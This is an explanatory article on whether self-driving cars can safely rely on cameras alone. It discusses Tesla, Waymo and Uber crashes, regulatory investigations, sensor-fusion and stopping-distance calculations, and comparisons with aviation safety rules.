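In Tempe, the sensors worked, but recognition, prediction and supervision failed. Radar and lidar can detect an object even when a network can't classify it. This helps only if the car responds to unidentified objects in its path, and Uber's program depended too much on the object's label.

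A more recent case involves Waymo, whose driverless cars also carry cameras, radar and lidar. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that several of the cars entered a construction closure and that one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo says nobody was hurt and its cars hit nothing. The car that tried to get around the patrol cars had presumably detected them, so the failure was more likely in interpreting why they were there.

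### Road signs and signals

NHTSA is also investigating Teslas that drove through red lights or against the direction of traffic while using FSD. When it opened the case, NHTSA listed 58 incidents, 14 of them crashes, and 23 injuries. These totals don't show whether, in the red-light cases, the program failed to detect the light, matched it to the wrong lane, or detected it correctly and drove on.

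It is also unclear whether a recognition failure caused a fatal crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, where a Tesla Model 3 ran a stop sign and killed 82-year-old Stephen Field. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's data confirm that a driver-assistance system was on. FSD should stop at signs, but basic Autopilot isn't designed to, so if Autopilot was on, the car could have run the sign without any failure of recognition.

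As far as is known, nobody had tampered with the signs or lights in these cases. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (NDSS security conference, 2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues deliberately altered signs to test the sign recognition in commercial cars, using methods that had worked on research models. Some methods worked every time against a particular function of one system. Most did not work on other systems, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested.

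One likely reason is that many cars remember a sign after detecting it once, so an adversary who wants to hide a sign has to fool the car throughout its approach. Suppose an altered sign has a 90% chance of escaping detection at each of 20 moments. If the detections were independent, the car would miss the sign completely in only about 12% of approaches ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$). The true figure would be higher, because the car keeps seeing the same pattern and the detections aren't fully independent. Memory makes fake signs more effective, since they may need to fool the car only once.

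These tests show that adversarial examples can work on commercial cars. There seems to be no documented crash in which someone used one.

### A crisp packet mistaken for a gun

Camera systems can also cause harm by detecting a danger that isn't there. In October 2025, a program that searches security footage for guns raised an alert about a 16-year-old student who had been holding an empty Doritos packet, and armed police handcuffed him outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland.

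The program reported a gun, although a person who looked at the images could tell that there was none. Communication then failed too. According to the principal's letter to families, the school system's security staff had checked the alert and cancelled it. The principal, apparently unaware of this, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. Omnilert, the company that makes the program, said it had worked as intended, because its purpose is to pass possible threats to people to check.

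A program that looks for guns in schools will produce mostly false alarms even if it is very accurate, because guns there are so rare. If it wrongly flags one in a million of the objects it examines, and only one in a billion is a gun, about 1,000 alerts will be false for every real one. People have to check each alert, and everyone involved has to learn the result before acting.

### Why crash counts are hard to interpret

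None of these cases shows how often camera systems fail. That would take a rate for the condition in question:

$$\text{crash rate} = \frac{\text{crashes in that condition}}{\text{miles driven in that condition}}$$

A Tesla representative said in April 2026 that customers had driven close to 10 billion miles with FSD, according to MarketBeat. Nine crashes in 10 billion miles is about one per 1.1 billion miles. But all nine crashes happened in poor visibility, and nobody has published how many of the miles did. If 5% of them did, the crash rate in poor visibility would be one per 56 million miles, and if 0.1% did, it would be one per 1.1 million. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, but not for mileage by visibility, so even a full answer wouldn't provide this rate. Comparing FSD with people would also require the human crash rate in the same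 glare and fog.

The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data had prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. According to a letter published by Senator Markey's office, a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it to Tesla, so the worst cases may be missing. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes federal crash records so heavily redacted that it is unclear what the public can learn from them.

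Crash counts for a supervised system also leave out every time the driver took over soon enough to prevent a crash. FSD could often lose sight of the road and still have few crashes if drivers are attentive.

The totals from different investigations are not comparable either:

| Subject of NHTSA's investigation | Vehicles | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| FSD in poor visibility | 3.2 million | 9 |
| FSD and traffic violations | 2.9 million | 14 |
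| Actually Smart Summon | nearly 2.6 million | about 100 |
| Unexpected braking in Teslas | 695,000 | 0 |
| Automated cars from Avride | about 200 | 16 |

NHTSA is investigating automated cars developed by the company Avride for changing lanes into other vehicles and failing to avoid objects. Avride's crash total per vehicle is almost 30,000 times that of FSD in poor visibility, but that doesn't make its cars 30,000 times as dangerous. A test car may be on the road all day, and its operator has to report many minor crashes, while the FSD total includes only crashes in conditions such as glare, fog and dust.

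## Is it safe to rely on cameras alone?

Nobody has published evidence that relying on cameras alone is safe in a car without a driver. People drive mainly by sight, so good enough cameras and software could in principle do the same. The open questions are whether current cameras and software are good enough, and what a car does when its cameras record too little information.

### Tesla's case for cameras

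Tesla once valued radar highly. Fortune (2016) reported that the company would make radar Autopilot's primary sensor. IPVM reproduces a description of the cars' hardware from Tesla's website, in which Tesla calls radar "capable of seeing through heavy rain, fog, dust and even the car ahead".

In May 2021 Tesla stopped fitting radar to the Model 3 and Model Y in North America. According to Electrek (2021), Tesla at first limited Autosteer, which keeps a car in its lane, to 75 miles per hour and made the cars stay further behind the vehicle ahead. In October 2022 it began removing the ultrasonic sensors that detect nearby objects during parking. Electrek's *Tesla announces it’s moving away from ultrasonic sensors* (2022) lists four features, including automatic parking, that new cars lacked for a time. Tesla replaced the sensors with an occupancy network, which uses camera images to estimate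 which parts of the space around the car contain something. Such a network can detect an obstacle without identifying what it is, but only if the obstacle shows up in the images.

Tesla's main argument is that engineers design roads for people, who drive with their eyes and brains, so a car with cameras and a neural network should be able to use the same roads. Musk argued in April 2021 that cameras deliver several orders of magnitude more data per second than radar or lidar, according to 42HOW (2021). Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, thought camera data had become so much better that radar no longer added much, InsideEVs reports. Of these sensors, only a camera can tell a red light from a green one. But the amount of data is a poor measure of its value, because a photograph of fog has as many pixels as one of a clear road.

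Cameras also cost less than lidar, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*, although the exact figures are commercially sensitive. A company with cheaper cars can sell more of them, and each one can supply video for training. Tesla has delivered more than 10 million cars, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, 苏's (2026) report on its third-quarter results. This supply of video may be Tesla's best argument for relying on cameras alone, since larger and more varied training sets have improved recognition more than almost any other change, but more data can't restore an object that is missing from the image.

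### The case for radar and lidar

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, accepts part of Tesla's argument. In a talk quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026), he calls cameras alone a reasonable choice for driver assistance or for roughly matching human drivers. But he thinks that if a company wants to do much better than human drivers, weak sensors will lead to "a safety curve that flattens out way too early".

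His reason is that the sensors fail in different conditions. A camera depends on light from the sun, street lamps or headlights, so darkness and glare affect it. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works day and night. Radar uses radio waves, which pass through fog, rain and snow much better than light does. It also measures an object's speed from the Doppler effect, the change in frequency of waves that reflect off something moving.

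Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to many carmakers, has developed one program that drives with cameras only and another that drives with radar and lidar only. It intends each to be able to drive the car alone, so that an object one program misses doesn't cause a crash.

Musk and Dolgov each have a product to sell, so the points they agree on are notable. In May 2021, while Tesla was removing radar, Musk told Electrek's editor in a private message that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". He added that no such radar existed, but the editor pointed him to some that did. Electrek published the exchange in *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025). Tesla later developed a high-resolution radar for some Model S and Model X cars. According to TeslaMagz, Musk said that it couldn't compare with cameras, so Tesla turned it off. Tesla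 doesn't appear to have published the comparison.

### The comparison with human drivers

Human drivers show that driving by sight is possible, but not that a particular camera and network can do it. A person with normal eyesight can distinguish details about one-sixtieth of a degree apart. To match that, a camera needs about 60 pixels per degree, more than many car cameras have. However, people see this sharply only at the centre of their gaze and can be distracted by a phone, while a car's cameras can continuously cover every direction at once.

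People are still better than networks at recognizing objects in unusual poses if they have a second or two, though networks have partly caught up. A car often has less than a second to react, so this advantage matters less on a fast road than in a laboratory. People also understand why things are where they are, so a driver who sees patrol cars holding back traffic will probably guess that the road ahead is closed.

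Drivers can also lower the sun visor, slow down in fog or decide not to set off. Many don't, which is one reason people crash in fog. Matching people would therefore mean accepting many crashes. A camera-only car that lacks a careful driver's caution may do worse than that driver, even if it recognises objects equally well.

### A pedestrian 100 metres away

Suppose a car has a camera with 1,280 pixels across a view of 50 degrees, or 25.6 pixels per degree. A pedestrian 0.5 metres wide and 1.7 metres tall, standing 100 metres ahead, covers about 0.29 by 0.97 degrees. In the image, that is

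$$0.29 \times 25.6 \approx 7 \text{ pixels wide and } 0.97 \times 25.6 \approx 25 \text{ pixels tall}$$

or 175 pixels in all. The eyes of an attentive driver could pick out about 17 by 58 details in the same figure.

An image of a pedestrian measuring 7 by 25 pixels can be enough to recognise them. People can recognise objects in carefully chosen patches with about 225 grey values, and a colour image of the pedestrian has 525 numbers. The surrounding road and movement between images provide more clues. But an image this small leaves few pixels to spare if the pedestrian is partly hidden, crouching or badly lit.

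The car also needs room to stop. Its stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $t$ the delay before braking and $a$ how hard it brakes. At 70 miles per hour, or 31.3 metres per second, a car that reacts in half a second and slows by 7 metres per second every second needs about 86 metres. If its software first detects the pedestrian at 100 metres, it has less than half a second to spare.

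On a wet road, the car might slow by only 4 metres per second each second. It would need 138 metres to stop, and at that distance the pedestrian covers about 5 by 18 pixels. With twice as many pixels in each direction across the same view, the pedestrian would cover about 11 by 36, so a sharper camera lets the car detect people from further away.

Sharper cameras help much less when an object looks like its background. In October 2026 Musk wrote that the main obstacle to running Tesla's driverless taxis later at night was avoiding pets that are hard to see, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac". Such a kitten, 15 centimetres tall and 20 metres away, would be about 11 pixels tall in the camera described above, but those pixels would be nearly the same shade as the road. Lidar doesn't need this contrast, because it measures distance and shape.

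Lambert (2026) reports in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* that Tesla's Robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, had just extended its hours to 11 pm. When it started in June 2025, with an employee in each car, it ran until midnight. Tesla was evidently restricting its cars to conditions it trusted them to handle.

### Sensors that disagree

Musk's other argument is that more sensors can make a car less safe. In an April 2021 post, reproduced in CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk Shares A Bit More Detail About Tesla FSD’s Pure Vision* (2021), he asked, "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" He favored improving vision, which he considered more precise. In August 2025 he wrote that lidar and radar reduce safety because of "sensor contention".

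Radar can have trouble telling obstacles from harmless objects, especially if it is older. A radar that can't measure height may detect a metal sign above the road and a stopped truck in much the same way. The car must then either brake for both, often needlessly, or ignore both and get no help from the radar with stopped trucks.

But a car doesn't have to believe one sensor and ignore the other. When both measure the same object, a program can weight each measurement by its reliability:

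$$\hat{d} = \frac{d_1/\sigma_1^2 + d_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}$$

Here $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two measured distances, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are their typical errors. If a camera puts a truck at 100 metres, give or take 10, and radar puts it at 90 metres, give or take 1, the combined estimate is 90.1 metres, with a typical error slightly smaller than the radar's. Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur whom Electrek quotes in reply to Musk, mentions Kalman filters, which repeat this kind of calculation as new measurements arrive.

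The car's decision is harder when only one sensor detects an object. Suppose half of the radar's alarms are real, and the camera doesn't show an obstacle. In clear weather the camera misses only one obstacle in 10,000, so the alarm is almost certainly false, and the car should ignore it. In fog the camera might miss half of them, which makes the chance of a real obstacle one in three, and the car should slow down. The car therefore needs to detect how well its camera is working. NHTSA is investigating crashes in which Tesla's warning software allegedly failed to do this.

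Musk's argument also implies that removing radar should have reduced false braking, but NHTSA found that some of the unexpected braking coincided with Tesla's switch to cameras alone. This doesn't prove that radar prevents false braking, because Tesla's new software may have been unfinished. Electrek accepts that badly combined sensor data can make driving harder, but points out that Waymo and Baidu run driverless taxis that use several kinds of sensor.

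### How much a second sensor adds

Suppose two sensors each miss one obstacle in 10,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in 100 million cases. But some conditions, such as mud or thick snow on the car, can disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If $p$ is the chance that a sensor misses an obstacle and $\beta$ is the share of its misses with a common cause, the chance that both miss is about

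$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

With $p$ = 1/10,000 and $\beta$ = 1%, the chance that both sensors miss an obstacle is about one in a million, a hundred times higher than if their misses were independent. If 10% of the misses have a common cause, adding the second sensor reduces missed obstacles only about tenfold, however rarely each sensor fails.

The result also depends on when the car brakes. In the table, each sensor is assumed to raise false alarms independently of the other, in one of every 1,000 cases without an obstacle.

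| When the car brakes | Missed obstacles, independent | Missed obstacles, 1% common cause | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor detects something (no second sensor) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Either of two sensors does | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 1 million | about 2 in 1,000 |
| Both sensors do | about 2 in 10,000 | about 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |

With two sensors, braking when either one detects something nearly doubles the false alarms, and braking only when both do nearly doubles the misses. This is a good reason to weigh the strength of the evidence from both sensors instead of just counting how many detect something.

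Several cameras provide some of the same protection. If the sun blinds one or dirt covers it, another may still have a clear view. But darkness and fog affect all of them. Adding a second network that uses the same cameras may not help much, because networks trained on similar data tend to fail on the same images. Radar and lidar are more likely to fail at different times from a camera, although fog and heavy rain also affect lidar.

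A car can also fail to benefit from a second sensor. In the Uber crash in Tempe, radar and lidar detected the pedestrian in time, but a single program interpreted all the measurements, and its mistakes made those measurements useless.

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo has by far the best published safety record among driverless cars. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's September figures, which cover 271 million miles. Its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 injury crashes for Waymo, compared with 1,026 for human drivers.

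An outside study supports the overall result. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Companies with automated cars had to report even tiny scrapes, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard. Sixty-four of these involved driverless Waymo cars, which had travelled about 50 million miles.

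Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. That figure is based on 64 crashes, so chance could move it between about 60% and 76%. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but that figure is based on few crashes.

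Neither comparison isolates the effect of lidar and radar, because Waymo's cars have other advantages. No self-driving car gets drunk, tired or distracted. Waymo's cars also drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and a car with only cameras could be limited in the same way.

Driving style, or the places and times in which Waymo operates, probably accounts for some of the overall reduction in crashes. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, which good sensors could help explain. But other vehicles also ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than they ran into the back of other cars, and a car's sensors can do little to stop the driver behind it.

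Waymo could isolate the effect of lidar and radar by replaying its recordings without their data and counting the obstacles that its software would have missed. For a fair comparison, the software would need to be properly trained to use cameras alone. No company appears to have published such a test. On nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, programs that use both lidar and cameras have generally located objects more accurately than programs that use only cameras, though these results don't measure how often the programs would crash.

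### Camera-only crash rates

No comparable record exists for cameras alone. In July 2026, Tesla said that its driverless taxis had covered more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). It is unclear which incidents would count as notable. Even if there were no injuries, the distance is too short to show much. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers have about one injury crash per 264,000 miles in the places where Waymo operates, or about 1.4 in 380,000 miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about a 25% chance ($e^{-1.4}$) of covering 380,000 miles without an injury crash.

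苏 reports that the total had grown to nearly 3.2 million kilometres (about 2 million miles) by the end of September. Human drivers would have about eight injury crashes over that distance, so a complete count of Tesla's injury crashes would be much stronger evidence. A fair comparison would also have to allow for the service's limited area and hours.

Tesla has far more data on FSD, but a person supervises every trip, so the results describe the driver and the program together. By some measures, the results also seem to be getting worse. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post by a critic of the company, counts 950 Tesla crashes with airbags deployed from January to September 2026. It reports that city crashes rose by 186% in a year and motorway crashes by 160%. The post argues that crashes grew faster than mileage, partly because more of the driving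 now takes place in cities. Tesla advertises nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers have. Neither figure shows how safe the same cameras would be without a driver, or whether adding radar would make the supervised cars safer.

Ratings from standard crash-prevention tests aren't enough to show that cameras alone are safe, either. Tesla reported in 2022 that its cars without radar had kept or improved their ratings (Thubron, *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles*). But these tests use a small set of planned situations, while the crashes in dispute happened in glare, fog and dust.

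### Tests in fog and darkness

Direct comparisons in these conditions are scarce. In 2025 Mark Rober, who makes science videos, drove a Tesla on Autopilot and a car with lidar towards a child-sized dummy. The Tesla stopped when facing bright lights but hit the dummy in artificial fog and under heavy spray. It also drove through a wall painted to look like the road ahead. The car with lidar stopped each time. But a few runs in a video are weak evidence, and Autopilot is simpler than Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system.

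Musk points out that snow, rain and dust scatter lidar's light, and tests support him to some extent. In 2018 Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter tested four lidar sensors in a fog chamber, and the fog disturbed all of them. In 2020 Bijelic and a larger team tested a network that combined camera, lidar, radar and infrared images. It detected vehicles in real fog better than networks with only one kind of sensor, even though they had trained it in clear weather. This is fairly good evidence that combining sensors helps, at least for a research system.

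Adding a sensor helps only if the software makes good use of it. Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS found in 2022 that cars with automatic braking for pedestrians had about 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall. She found no clear reduction on unlit roads at night, even though some of the cars had radar as well as cameras.

### Slowing down, handing over and stopping

A car doesn't need perfect sensors if it responds safely when they fail. The simplest response is to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance the car can see. With the same braking and half-second delay as before, a car that can see 50 metres ahead should go no faster than about 52 miles per hour. At 20 metres, the limit is about 30 miles per hour. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react should stay below 40 miles per hour when visibility is 50 metres.

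Slowing down protects against obstacles that the software recognises late, but not against those it never recognises. It can also be dangerous on a motorway, where the driver behind may not expect it, and stopping in a traffic lane in fog is even more dangerous.

Handing over to a person takes time. At 70 miles per hour a car travels more than 300 metres in ten seconds, so it has to alert the driver well before it reaches the fog. A car without a steering wheel has nobody to hand over to, so it has to slow down, pull over or not set off at all. Tesla's taxis in effect do the last of these late at night.

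A car also needs to detect poor visibility without raising too many false alarms. If visibility is too poor for safe driving one moment in 1,000, a program that detects 99% of those moments but wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about ten false warnings for every correct one. A car that stopped at every warning would be unusable, and a driver who heard an alarm each time would learn to ignore it. The car can instead slow down slightly at first, which causes little disruption if the warning is false, and slow further if the evidence gets stronger.

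### Whether networks know when they are unsure

Relying on cameras alone is usually only partly safe. A network can assign a probability above 99% to its label for a pattern that means nothing to people, so its probabilities are a poor measure of uncertainty.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues showed in 2017 that many accurate networks were overconfident, and that dividing all the scores by one number before applying softmax largely corrected this on ordinary images. For scores of 5, 3 and 1, dividing by 2 lowers the top label's probability from 0.867 to 0.665 without changing the ranking of the labels. Engineers choose the divisor using photographs that the network didn't learn from, so that answers with a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time.

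This correction doesn't carry over reliably to unfamiliar images. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues found in 2019 that even corrected probabilities became less trustworthy as images became more distorted. Averaging several separately trained networks worked better, but their probabilities also became less reliable, so a car's confidence estimates are least dependable in the conditions where it most needs them.

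If a car's software fails to detect a pedestrian in fog, it can't report low confidence in that detection, because there is none. A laboratory classifier always receives an image of something, so it can at least report low confidence in its label. The car's software therefore has to assess visibility across the whole view, for example by measuring how far ahead it can still detect lane markings. Radar and lidar provide an independent check, because if they detect an object that the cameras miss, the cameras may be failing.

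### Rules for cars and aircraft

US federal rules don't require radar or lidar in automated cars. Carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA asked Tesla 21 questions about how it had certified the Cybercab, which it now uses for some of its taxi rides, and set a deadline of 30 October 2026 for its answers. In 2024 the agency adopted a standard for automatic braking that covers pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The standard specifies how cars must perform, including in tests for false braking, but carmakers choose the sensors.

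Companies have to report crashes of automated cars but not how many miles the cars drive. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage by city. Teoh and colleagues found that other companies released little or no mileage data, so the researchers couldn't calculate those companies' crash rates. Requiring companies to report mileage, broken down by weather and light, would do a lot to settle whether it is safe to rely on cameras alone.

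Nine EU countries now allow FSD with a driver supervising it. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which many countries apply, sets stricter conditions for systems that don't need constant supervision. The car has to detect conditions that shorten the range of its sensors and compensate for them, for example by slowing down or handing back control. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car normally has to wait at least ten seconds and then stop.

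Rules for large airliners are stricter about relying on one sensor. No single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, and engineers aim to keep the chance of catastrophe below one in a billion per flight hour. Boeing's 737 MAX fell short of this standard. One of its systems relied on a single sensor for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False readings made the system push the nose down, leading to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. The revised system compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree.

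Having three angle-of-attack sensors didn't prevent an incident on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 in 2014. Two of them froze at nearly the same position, and the flight computers used those two readings because they agreed. The computers lowered the nose, and the aircraft lost height until the pilots disabled part of the system. Because this was a common-cause failure, a fourth sensor of the same kind might have frozen too.

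Pilots also have a fixed rule for poor visibility. On many approaches through cloud, they may descend on instruments only to a set height, often 200 feet. If they can't see the runway or its lights by then, they must climb away, however confident they are that the runway is there.
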